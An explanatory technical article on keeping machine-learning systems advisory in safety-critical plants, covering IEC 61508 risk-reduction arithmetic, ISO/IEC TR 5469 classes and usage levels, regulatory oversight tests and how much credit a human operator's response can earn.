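# Keeping machine learning advisory: the human check as a safety barrier

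## Safety functions, risk reduction and why machine learning does not fit

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must work correctly to keep people from harm, such as the trip that stops a pump before a tank overflows. Its basic international standard is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems in every industry. Machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by an engineer, fits that standard badly. Designers who want to use it anyway often let the model only recommend safety-critical actions, and a person confirms, rejects or overrides each recommendation before it can affect anything. Such a system is called advisory, and the person's step is the human check. The human check has to stop the model's errors, so the system's safety depends on how often people catch them.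 The methods for quantifying this come from work on valves, sensors and pumps.

### Hazards, safety functions and barriers

In a simple example, a pump fills a storage tank with petrol. The tank, pump and pipework are the equipment under control, the standard's term for the plant or machinery whose risks the safety measures address. The petrol is a hazard, a potential source of harm, and an overflow is a hazardous event. Normally, a control system stops the pump at the working level. If that control fails, the level keeps rising and further defences are needed. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017) shows these as lines above the normal band: an alarm level at which an operator should act, a trip level at which an automatic system shuts the process down, and finally a mechanical device.

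The automatic trip performs a safety function, which means it achieves or maintains a safe state in response to a specific hazardous event. Here the function might be to close the inlet valve when the level reaches 95 per cent. This definition comes from IEC 61508, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats it. The Indian document adopts ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, an international report on AI and functional safety, without changes. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts everything the function needs as part of the safety-related system, including utilities such as the power supply.

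The term "barrier" is broader and covers any measure, technical or human, that a risk assessment counts as reducing the chance or severity of harm. The trip is a barrier, and so is the operator who hears the alarm and closes the valve by hand.

### Putting a number on a barrier

A barrier's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it fails when it is needed. Suppose the tank's ordinary level control fails once in 10 years, and the trip fails to close the valve 5 times in every 1,000 demands, giving it a PFD of 0.005. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years, instead of once in 10 years without the trip. The trip makes overflows 200 times rarer, so its risk reduction factor is 200, which is one divided by the PFD. A barrier's credit is the risk reduction factor that a safety assessment allows for it.

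IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop presentation from a cross-industry group, gives the bands for functions that, like the trip, act only on demand:

| Safety integrity level | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | over 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | over 100, up to 1,000 |
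| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The trip in the example falls in SIL 2. Functions that operate continuously have a limit on failures per hour instead, as Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* sets out. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* uses the term "sub-SIL" for functions with a risk reduction factor of ten or less.

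Most plants have several barriers against the same event, and multiplying their factors can overstate the protection they provide together. Suppose, for illustration, that the tank operator fails to answer the high-level alarm in time on one occasion in ten, which gives a factor of 10. Multiplying this by a factor of 200 for the trip would give a combined factor of 2,000 and an estimate of one overflow every 20,000 years.

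That multiplication holds only if the two barriers fail independently. The general rule is:

P(both fail) = P(trip fails) × P(operator fails, given that the trip has failed)

Now suppose the alarm and the trip share one level sensor, and a stuck sensor causes 4 of the trip's 5 failures in 1,000. A stuck sensor also silences the alarm, so the operator does nothing. Measured separately, the trip would still have a PFD of 0.005, and the alarm and operator a PFD of 0.1. Together they fail on about 4.1 occasions in 1,000, a combined risk reduction factor of roughly 240. Adding the alarm and operator to the trip therefore reduces risk by a factor of only about 1.2, instead of the 10 implied by their separate PFD.

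Engineers call this common cause failure, and it can account for most of the PFD in a realistic calculation. The worked example from The 61508 Association includes a pair of shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow. With the association's formulas and failure rates, one valve has a PFD of about 0.0095, and two with no shared causes of failure would have a PFD of about 0.00012. The association assumes that 10 per cent of valve failures have a cause that disables both valves, which raises the pair's PFD to 0.00105, more than eight times as high. Shared causes contribute about nine-tenths of that figure.

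Testing also affects risk reduction. The complete function in the example (sensors, logic and valves) has a risk reduction factor of 777, which drops to 295 when the calculation allows for more common-cause failure among the three sensors and for periodic tests that miss some faults.

### Random and systematic failures

This arithmetic applies to random hardware failures, such as a valve sticking or a transistor burning out. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but engineers can estimate the failure rate from large numbers of similar parts in service.

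IEC 61508 defines systematic failures as failures "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove. Suppose the tank's gauge calculates the level from the pressure at the bottom, and an engineer set it up for water. Petrol is lighter than water, so at every filling the gauge reads low and the trip acts too late. A second gauge with the same setting makes the same error at the same moment, so ordinary redundancy does not help. Software faults are also systematic, since code does not wear out. According to TR 5469, functional safety concentrated on random hardware failures when safety functions were purely hardware, and its focus moved to systematic failures as software took over more of those functions.

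The failure rate of an undiscovered mistake is unknown, so IEC 61508 controls systematic failures through the way people develop the system. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the scope of the draft third edition of the standard's software part. The draft requires developers to specify the software's safety functions, follow a defined series of life-cycle phases, and apply techniques for avoiding and controlling faults, which are graded by the integrity the function needs.

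For the tank, the hazard analysis might produce a requirement that the valve close within ten seconds of the level reaching 95 per cent. A programmer writes a module to meet it. Reviewers compare the module with the requirement, and testers try levels just below and just above the threshold, then unplug the sensor cable. Confidence in the software depends on an assessor being able to start from any hazard on the list and trace it to the requirement, the code and the test result.

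### What goes wrong with a trained model

Suppose the owner replaces the gauge with a neural network that judges the level from camera images. Engineers label ten thousand pictures and train the network until its answers match the labels. The pictures and the loss function (the formula that scores errors during training) take the place of the specification, and TR 5469 treats this as the first obstacle to verification. There is no written requirement to disregard foam on the surface, so a reviewer has nothing to check the result against. If the pictures include foam, the network has probably learned something about it, though perhaps imperfectly; otherwise it has learned nothing about it.

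In conventional safety software, an engineer can usually add a protection against one risk and test it alone. The equivalent for a neural network is adding training data, and images added to handle foam may change how the network performs at night.

Test coverage suffers for a related reason. Testers of ordinary software work from the structure of both the problem and the code, and because the two roughly correspond, a manageable set of tests covers most of what matters. A network's internal structure does not correspond to the problem in this way, so a correct answer on one image guarantees little about a very similar one. Small, seemingly random changes to an image can make a deep network misclassify it. TR 5469 also warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence, which matters a good deal if the next safeguard is a person reading the screen. Conditions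 also drift, and a new lamp above the tank may be enough to make the training images unrepresentative.

In principle, enough trials could show that a network works without anyone understanding it, and the sample sizes needed are not unreasonable. About 300 independent trials without a failure support a PFD below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, and about 3,000 support one below 0.001. But the trials have to resemble the demands that the plant will really face, which TR 5469 identifies as a key assumption of statistical evaluation. That resemblance is hardest to defend for rare emergencies, which are the occasions for which safety functions exist. The safety specialist Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, accepts that statistical techniques could work in theory but notes that their use on safety-related software is controversial. Ladkin also observes that standard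 verification mostly copes with older, symbolic AI, which works by explicit logic, so the difficulty lies with opaque learned behaviour rather than with all AI.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its three classes

Mature functional safety standards had not covered AI, and some had forbidden it. ISO and IEC published TR 5469 on 8 January 2024, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements, so it gives developers nothing to comply with. It is still legally relevant because, as Ladkin points out, courts look to both IEC standards and IEC technical reports for the profession's view of good practice.

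The report's best-known contribution is an example scheme that sorts AI technology into three classes, according to how far engineers can assure it:

- Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear function with hand-set parameters would qualify.
- Class II is technology that existing standards cover only in part, but for which engineers can identify additional methods of design, verification and validation that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
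- Class III is technology that existing standards cannot handle and for which no such additional methods are available. TR 5469 states that, at its publication, no suitable set of properties and methods was known that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

One product can contain components of different classes. The C++ libraries beneath a neural network may be Class I, while the deep learning model more likely belongs to Class II or III. The line between Class II and Class III depends on whether somebody can name adequate methods. Competent assessors could therefore disagree about the same network, and a model could move from Class III to Class II as methods improve.

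*Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, a technical specification that is to set requirements, whereas TR 5469 is only informative. Part 3 of that series, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a listing from the Serbian standards body ISS. IEC 61508 is also under revision, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the new Part 1. The draft scope that BSI posted for that part covers Class I software, and Class II software in combination with TS 22440. It mentions Class III only in connection with the hardware that runs it.

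### The designer's choice

A designer with a useful but opaque model can try to certify it, surround it with technical limits, or make it advisory and rely on a person.

Certification means either assembling the extra evidence required for Class II or extracting what the model has learned and rewriting it as conventional software that reviewers can read. A model that stays in Class III cannot currently be certified.

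Technical limits shift the safety claim from the model to something simpler. TR 5469 describes a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor detects trouble, a supervisory function that confines the model's output to a safe range, and redundant models that vote. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation of the draft report, treated voting as the fallback where neither a backup nor safe limits exist. On the tank, a network could choose the pump speed while a plain level switch still closed the valve at 95 per cent. This is probably the best option where engineers can define a safe range, but often they can't do so without severely restricting the model. If the limits are too simple and tight, the system behaves much like the limiter alone. Voting models can share faults, especially if they learned from the same data. The protection also has to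 stay switched on. Ladkin recalls the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking in favour of its own system, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision.

The advisory route is attractive from a regulatory standpoint because TR 5469 also grades AI by usage level, from A1 to D. At level D, where the model has no effect on the safety function, the report's table allows even Class III technology under existing risk reduction concepts. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, claim that level for a system to help operators while a ship takes on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, one part of the system estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings and another forecasts how the gas will spread,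 with confidence bounds, in seconds rather than the hours a physical simulation needs. Operators can then act before the gas reaches the concentration at which it can burn, about 4 per cent in air. If they do nothing, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves at that limit, whatever the models predicted. The design is not yet ready for use on a ship, since the researchers trained and tested the models on data from an open-ended channel.

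With the shutdown in place, an operator who believes a wrong forecast loses an early warning or takes an unnecessary precaution. Without it, the operator becomes the last barrier, and the risk assessment needs a PFD for that person. IEC 61508 offers limited help. The draft scope at BSI acknowledges that a person can form part of a safety-related system, but adds that the document does not consider human factors in detail. TR 5469 cautions that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce risk to a suitable level and can introduce risks of its own. Its example is a driver who, unaware of black ice on the road, cannot see why the automated car is going so carefully and takes over.

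## How the advisory arrangement works and how standards and regulators classify it

An advisory system's output passes through several stages before it affects anything. For the petrol tank, a neural network turns a camera image into an output such as "82 per cent full, continue filling", which appears on a control-room screen. The operator weighs this against other available information, such as the size of the delivery and the time since pumping began, then either lets the pump run or closes the inlet valve.

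Each stage can fail. Foam can hide the surface from the camera, or the network can misread a clear picture. If the network assigns almost equal probability to 82 and 96 per cent but the screen shows only 82, the operator has little reason to doubt the figure. An operator who does doubt it may still close the wrong valve. The PFD for the operator therefore has to cover everything from the display to the valve, because noticing an error doesn't reduce the damage unless the operator also stops it.

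The check also depends on what the person can see besides the output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a hospital tool that examines head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. The radiologist or emergency doctor reviews these flags and also interprets the images, so they can still find a bleed that the tool missed. A tank operator who sees only "82 per cent" can judge whether the number is plausible, but not whether the network read the picture correctly.

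In the hospital example, a senior radiologist also audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for drift in the tool's performance. An audit after treatment may protect later patients, but the current patient depends on the doctor who sees the output first. In a risk assessment, a person can count as a barrier against a particular error only if they can act before it causes harm.

### What happens if the person does nothing

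The operator may be away from the screen, busy with another alarm or simply unsure. Four common arrangements give different results in that case.

In the confirmation arrangement, the system proposes an action and waits for approval. If the operator does nothing, the plant carries on as before, which may or may not be safe. Waiting is safe when the proposal is to start filling, but when it is to close the valve at 95 per cent, the petrol keeps rising until the operator approves. Designers therefore need to check whether the default is safe for each kind of output, because a general statement that "nothing happens without human approval" is not evidence of safety.

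In the override arrangement, the system acts and a person can stop or reverse it. If the person does nothing, the output stands, whether right or wrong. Strictly speaking, this is not an advisory system, because the output takes effect without anyone's decision, though both arrangements may be called "human in the loop". Ladkin cites two fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle, a crossing truck in one and a metal guardrail in the other. In both, the driver could have braked at any time but did not react.

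The person can also judge first, with the AI giving a second opinion. If the two disagree and the person does nothing further, the human judgement stands. A wrong AI output then causes harm only if it persuades the person to abandon a correct answer. This protection disappears if the software lets people skip making their own judgement first, since they are then just confirming the AI's answer.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models this difference for engineers who use AI to look for hazards in a design. When engineers see the AI's list first, it can narrow the range of hazards they think of and draw their effort into checking the ones listed. In the model, both effects disappear when engineers write their own list first and then ask the AI for gaps, but they may still doubt a finding that the AI did not also report. The argument is theoretical, and experiments would be needed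 to measure how large these effects are.

Finally, the AI may only raise alarms. If the operator ignores one, the process continues towards the hazard. An operator who only responds to alarms can dismiss false ones but can't catch a hazard the AI misses, because nothing prompts them to look. To catch it, they need a separate duty to check the tank and enough time to do so.

### Where advice fits among the usage levels

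The usage levels in TR 5469 describe how an AI element relates to a safety function. The definitions below are paraphrased, and the tank examples are illustrative.

| Usage level | Definition | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | The network closes the valve at 95 per cent |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, with no automated decisions possible | The network looks for signs that the level sensor is faulty |
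| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An AI tool drafts the logic of the automatic trip |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions possible | An AI tool drafts the logic of a display that only shows the sensor's condition |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The network sets the pump speed, which changes how often the trip must act |
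| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it has no effect on it | The network sorts delivery paperwork on an isolated computer |

The level determines which technology a designer may use. At levels A1 to C, a Class II model must meet additional requirements, a Class III model is unacceptable for now, and any model must have finished learning before it goes into service. None of these restrictions applies at level D.

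TR 5469 has no usage level called "advisory", but an advisory system could be A2. The definition of a safety function includes "other risk reduction measures", which under TR 5469 explicitly include non-technical functions. If the risk assessment relies on the operator to close the valve, closing it is a safety function, and the network that supplies the level reading is arguably part of the system that performs it. The network makes no automated decision, so the system cannot be A1.

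The argument for level C is that the tank has an automatic trip and the operator just acts before the trip does. The advice can lower or raise how often the trip has to act, depending on how good it is. TR 5469's own example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system.

The same example casts some doubt on the level D claim that Flehmig and colleagues make for their hydrogen forecasts. They describe the forecasts as part of the safety-related system, because they improve the operators' awareness, but not part of the safety function, which the independent emergency shutdown performs. But operators who act on a good forecast will sometimes stop a leak before the shutdown is needed, and if they trust a bad forecast, the shutdown will have to handle more leaks.

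The earlier estimate of one tank overflow in 2,000 years assumed one demand on the trip every 10 years. If operators come to trust the network so much that the level reaches the trip once a year, the estimate becomes one overflow in 200 years, even though the trip is as reliable as before. Flehmig and colleagues could still defend level D by claiming no credit for early action and designing the shutdown for the highest plausible demand rate. Otherwise level C seems the better classification, and a Class III model would no longer be acceptable.

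Most of these cases can be settled by asking whether harm would follow if the person did what the output said, or did nothing because the AI raised no alarm. On a tank without a trip, an operator who believes a reading of 82 per cent when the true level is 97 per cent keeps pumping until the petrol overflows. The human check is then a barrier that needs a PFD, and A2 is the lowest level that a designer can reasonably claim. If a trip would stop the flow, the operator is not the last barrier and C may be right.

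Even a working trip does not always justify level C, however. Suppose the owner needs a total risk reduction factor of 2,000 and the trip provides 200. The remaining factor of 10 has to come from the operator, who relies on the network. TR 5469 notes that level C includes techniques that add risk reduction and whose failure "is not critical to the level of acceptable risk". Here the network's failure would be critical, so C is hard to defend. The designer therefore has to repeat the test for cases where the trip fails.

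### The human as supervisor

Clause 8.2 of TR 5469, on automation and control, calls whatever validates or approves a system's automated decisions a "supervisor". The supervisor can be a technical control function, but according to the clause this is sometimes not feasible, for instance when decisions are highly complex or the system has learned new behaviour. The supervisor can also be a person who intervenes in critical situations or acknowledges decisions. People may therefore end up supervising the cases for which engineers could not define a correct decision. They may do this well, since they can use context that no rule captures, but evidence is needed to show that they do.

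The clause also describes a further system, at level C or D, that helps the supervisor by simulating the outcome of each possible decision. In the tank example, it might show how full the tank will be in ten minutes if the pump keeps running. If the operator relies on the simulation to catch the network's errors, the simulation needs the same test as the network.

Clause 8.2 also has a more general scale of automation, taken from another ISO/IEC standard. "Assistance" means the system assists an operator, which fits most advisory systems. "Conditional automation" means the system performs a task continuously while an external agent is ready to take over, which fits many override arrangements. The scale describes who does the work, but not whether the person can detect a mistake.

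The driver on black ice, whom the clause uses to show how oversight can add risk, takes over from a car that is driving correctly. An assessment that considers only the errors a person catches would miss this. A fuller calculation, which assumes that every uncorrected error and every mistaken intervention leads to harm, is:

P(harm) = e × m + (1 − e) × w

Here e is the chance that the AI's output is wrong, m is the conditional miss rate (the chance that the person lets a wrong output through), and w is the chance that the person replaces a correct output with a harmful action. Suppose e is 0.01 and m is 0.2. If w is zero, the person reduces the chance of harm from 0.01 to 0.002, a factor of five. If w is one in 200, the chance of harm is about 0.007, and the reduction is only a factor of 1.4. If w is above roughly one in 124, the system would be safer without the person. This threshold falls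 as the AI becomes more accurate.

### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin questions the description of an AI subsystem that TR 5469 is based on. As quoted by Ladkin, it says the system combines a model, which holds knowledge about the application, with an algorithm that uses the model, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin calls such a model an oracle because it answers queries about its domain. The description fits advisory systems well, because the network gives an answer and someone else acts on it.

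It does not suit adaptive control, in which a neural network modifies the commands that go to the machinery. Ladkin's example is NASA's NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter whose control system let the pilot fly normally even when some control surfaces were unavailable. In such a controller, nothing queries the network, and the network's output is a command to the aircraft rather than a prediction. The quoted text compares the algorithm to a software library that contains little information about the application, but in adaptive control the part in the algorithm's position contains the neural network and can directly cause harm. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address adaptive controllers.

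The published version of TR 5469 differs from the passage that Ladkin quotes. It locates the knowledge in the trained parameters and describes the model as computing information from those parameters and the inputs. A control command could count as such information, so part of Ladkin's objection may no longer apply. The objection remains strong for controllers that keep learning in operation, because the classification table allows such learning only at level D.

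For advisory systems, the objection matters mainly when the design changes. If an owner connects the tank network's output directly to the valve, perhaps after operators have accepted every recommendation for months, the oracle becomes a controller. Its usage level has then changed, even if the network is the same, and the old safety argument no longer holds.

### The successor to TR 5469

ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is to add requirements to the guidance in TR 5469, remains unfinished. Flehmig and colleagues listed it as a committee draft in October 2026. According to a DIN project notice, Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance, and Part 3 examples.

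According to DIN, Part 1 covers AI inside a safety-related function, non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI tools for designing, developing and verifying safety functions. The scope statements for Parts 1 and 2 do not mention human oversight. An advisory system would presumably come under Part 1 if the person's response counted as a safety-related function, or if a conventional trip protected the plant from the system's effects. Siddique criticises Annex C of the draft Part 1, which covers the qualification of AI tools, for having no model of how a tool's output influences the engineer who reviews it. This criticism concerns engineers rather than operators, but the gap is similar.

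Other ISO/IEC documents deal with human control more directly. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, describes ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 as emphasising observability, the transfer of control, reactions to uncertainty and the verification of controllability. For the tank, that could mean testing whether an operator can take control of the pump from the network and how long the handover takes. The test would not show whether the operator would notice that a handover was needed. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (42105, listed as under publication) extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring throughout an AI system's life.

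### What three regulators ask of the person

Like standards writers, regulators have to classify advisory systems, and each uses a different test. The European Union asks whether people can oversee and overrule the system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether a clinician can examine the basis for a recommendation, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks how the person and the AI divide tasks and authority.

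Article 14 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

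They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated output. The article specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, so the Act does not treat advice as harmless. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained people with sufficient authority.

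*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of penalties and human oversight, interprets Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not merely be present. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification take the same approach to Article 6(3), which exempts some systems from the high-risk category. Adding a person does not secure the exemption if that person cannot overturn the output, as with a clerk who must approve whatever appears on the screen.

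Article 14 uses the word "effectively" but sets no rate at which overseers must catch errors and no method for measuring one. A provider could meet the automation bias provision with a training session, though awareness of a bias does not necessarily remove it. The high-risk duties are now due on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product safety law. Until late 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, contracts will determine whether a human fallback is real, if anything does. In February 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have adapted civil procedure to the problems of AI evidence.

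The FDA's test determines whether the agency regulates a product at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA interprets in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the recommendation. Another excludes software that analyses medical images, so the CT tool would still be a device however carefully the radiologist looked at the scan.

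In the EU, human oversight is an extra duty for a system that remains regulated, whereas in the United States the opportunity for independent review helps to take software outside device regulation. The American condition concerns what the software enables and what its developer intends, and does not require anyone to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch. A clear explanation can help a clinician find an error, but a busy clinician may not read it.

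EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning divides applications into three levels. Level 1, assistance to humans, covers AI that augments what a person can do (1A) and AI that supports decisions and the choice of actions (1B). Level 2, human-AI teaming, covers cooperation, where the AI performs tasks allocated to it (2A), and collaboration, where person and AI work together on a shared goal (2B). Level 3 is advanced automation. A system that recommends a diversion airport and leaves the choice to the pilot would be 1B.

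The concept paper adds human-factors objectives, under which developers consider how people will work with the system. The level still depends on how tasks and authority are divided, not on a measured rate of catching the AI's errors, even though a pilot with full authority over a decision can accept bad advice.

All three tests would be useful on the tank, because the owner should know whether the operator can stop the pump, see why the network gave its reading, and make the final decision. But an operator who can do all of this could still accept one wrong reading in three.

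### Can people do the job that oversight policies give them?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that this assumption is a basic flaw and contradicts the evidence, since people often defer to wrong advice and also override good advice.

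If Green is right, requiring human oversight does harm beyond the errors that people miss, because it can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lead an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. Blame may then fall on the frontline worker rather than on the agency that chose the tool or the company that sold it. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. Its case would then go to public review.

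Green writes about government, where the right answer is often disputed and may never be known. A tank operator has an easier task in one respect, because a physical measurement can show that the network was wrong. But serious errors are rare on a well-run site, so the operator gets little practice at catching them, and Green's demand for evidence applies equally. Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful about oversight in general, but they too warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

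The more optimistic position is that oversight works under conditions that designers can state and try to meet. Sterz and colleagues set out four such conditions in 2024 and argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if all four hold. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, explain them in terms that carry over easily to the tank:

- Causal power means having the means to intervene and reduce the risk. The operator needs a valve that closes in time.
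- Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise the risk and what to do about it. The operator needs some way of telling that 82 per cent is wrong.
- Self-control means being in charge of one's own actions. An exhausted or drunk operator does not qualify.
- Fitting intentions means being motivated to do the job properly, rather than to clear the screen and go home.

The regulators' tests appear to cover these conditions only partly. The AI Act covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well, and its provision on automation bias touches on self-control. The FDA's condition on independent review mainly concerns epistemic access, and EASA's levels mainly concern who has causal power. None of the three does much to establish that the overseer wants to look for errors.

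A small study by Faas and colleagues suggests that keeping overseers motivated is a practical problem. In four workshops, people with backgrounds in computer science and psychology checked an AI's grading of student answers. Each participant had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer understanding of their role, more insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers. These findings describe how oversight felt to the participants, so they provide little evidence about how many grading errors people catch.

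The four conditions only partly answer Green's argument. They show that failure is not inevitable and identify what a designer should work on, but somebody still has to demonstrate that they hold for a particular operator, screen and shift. Epistemic access is the hardest to establish in advance, because the most direct evidence that people can recognise the AI's errors comes from testing whether they do. Both sides need evidence from the actual task, and they differ mainly over what to assume until they have it. Green's presumption is safer for a barrier against serious harm.

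Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, which suits a risk assessment. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person also leaves correct outputs alone, and the person and AI together do better than either would separately.

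To catch the tank network's wrong readings, an operator must at least be able to detect errors, and the black-ice driver example shows why it also matters to leave correct outputs alone. Operators can be better or worse at both. An operator who meets all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions might stop 90 or 99 of every 100 wrong readings. Those rates give risk reduction factors of 10 and 100, a difference as large as a whole safety integrity level.

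## How much risk reduction a human response can be credited with

If the tank owner needs the operator to reduce risk by a factor of 10, the operator can fail on at most one demand in ten. Chemical and oil companies have long had to decide when they can credit a person, usually one who answers an alarm, with this much risk reduction. Many use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which covers one accident scenario at a time. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the PFD of each barrier that qualifies, then compares the result with the frequency the company will tolerate.

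The tank with its trip is estimated to overflow 0.0005 times a year. If the owner tolerates only a tenth of that, the overflow frequency must fall by another factor of 10. The operator can provide that reduction only by qualifying as an independent protection layer, which is a barrier that works whatever the initiating event was and whether or not the other barriers have failed.

### The tests for an independent protection layer

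The criteria come from guidelines that the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, published in 2015. Those guidelines and the center's 2001 book on LOPA both allow a human response to be credited with risk reduction. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) set out the criteria and add their own methods for checking them. They are consultants whose firm, Process Improvement Institute, holds the copyright in one of the methods, so they have a commercial interest in its use.

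The first criterion is independence, which means that no single failure may disable two layers, or both start the event and disable the response to it. This applies to everything the response needs, down to the small pipes that connect a sensor to the vessel. An operator whose mistake started the event also gets no credit for correcting it, because the fatigue, distraction or faulty instructions behind the mistake may still be present.

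Bridges and colleagues reproduce part of a hazard study in which operators draw liquid from storage spheres and must switch to another sphere before the level gets too low. The plant inspects the level gauge's low-level alarm every year, but the study gives the alarm no credit because the operator was relying on the same level indication when they failed to switch. A second alarm with its own transmitter could receive credit if operators have more than 60 minutes to respond, the plant writes the response down, and every operator practises it once a year.

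A tank operator who knows the level only from the neural network has the same problem. If the network shows 82 per cent when the tank is nearly full, it is both the cause of the hazard and the operator's only source of information. The operator's response then fails the independence test, however attentive they are.

The second criterion is that the response can prevent the event. The operator must be strong enough to turn the valve, fast enough to do it in time, and available in the relevant mode of operation, such as start-up. The third is validation, which means the site needs evidence, preferably from drills, that its operators succeed as often as the claimed risk reduction requires. Bridges and colleagues say that some organisations wrongly believe a procedure and a training programme are enough. The last criterion is an audit of the training, procedures and validation data, typically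 after one year and then every five years.

### The time budget

Process safety time is the time from the deviation to the accident if nobody intervenes. The maximum allowable response time is how long the operator has to finish responding. Bridges and colleagues usually want it to be no more than half the process safety time. They also want it to be more than 10 minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant, or more than 5 minutes if they can do everything from the control room.

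Say the petrol takes 40 minutes to rise from the alarm level to the point of overflow. The operator then has 20 minutes. An illustrative budget might be:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Detect: the alarm sounds and the operator notices it | 2 |
| Diagnose: the operator decides what is wrong and what to do | 5 |
| Act: the operator walks to the inlet valve and closes it | 8 |
| Total | 15 |

The consultants allow 5 minutes for diagnosis when the signal is clear, the process is simple, a written guide is to hand and somebody is always in the control room. They allow 10 minutes for a complex process, which would use up the whole 20 minutes. They give no figure for a fault that nobody has anticipated, and say that the response to it cannot count in LOPA.

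Without the alarm, the operator may have no reason to doubt the level on the screen and may learn the true level only by reading a gauge on the tank every 30 minutes. Detection alone can then take 30 minutes of the budget, and the response may come too late even if the operator decides quickly and acts perfectly.

### The usual factor of 10

A response that meets all the criteria normally gets a PFD of 0.1, or a risk reduction factor of 10. Bridges and colleagues treat this as the most credit LOPA allows, and they give a response no credit if they calculate a PFD above 0.1.

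Opinions in industry vary widely on how much credit to give a human response. Many organisations are reluctant to give any because people make mistakes. The consultants reply that instruments fail too, and that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. Some of the more generous estimates put the risk reduction at a factor of 100. Bridges and colleagues cite nuclear control-room estimates from 1983, which give a 90 per cent chance of a correct diagnosis when the operator has at least 10 minutes and 99 per cent with 40 minutes. These estimates cover only diagnosis, but the operator must also notice the problem and carry out the action.

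In Britain, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* divides alarm functions that protect against major accidents into two classes, according to the risk reduction factor claimed for them. If the factor is 10 or less, the function is a "low integrity safety instrumented alarm function" and needs more documentation, training, testing and management than an ordinary alarm. If the factor is more than 10, the function is a "safety instrumented alarm function", and the site must manage it as a safety instrumented system, the category that includes automatic trips. The relevant standard, BS EN 61511, allows an operator to be part of such a system.

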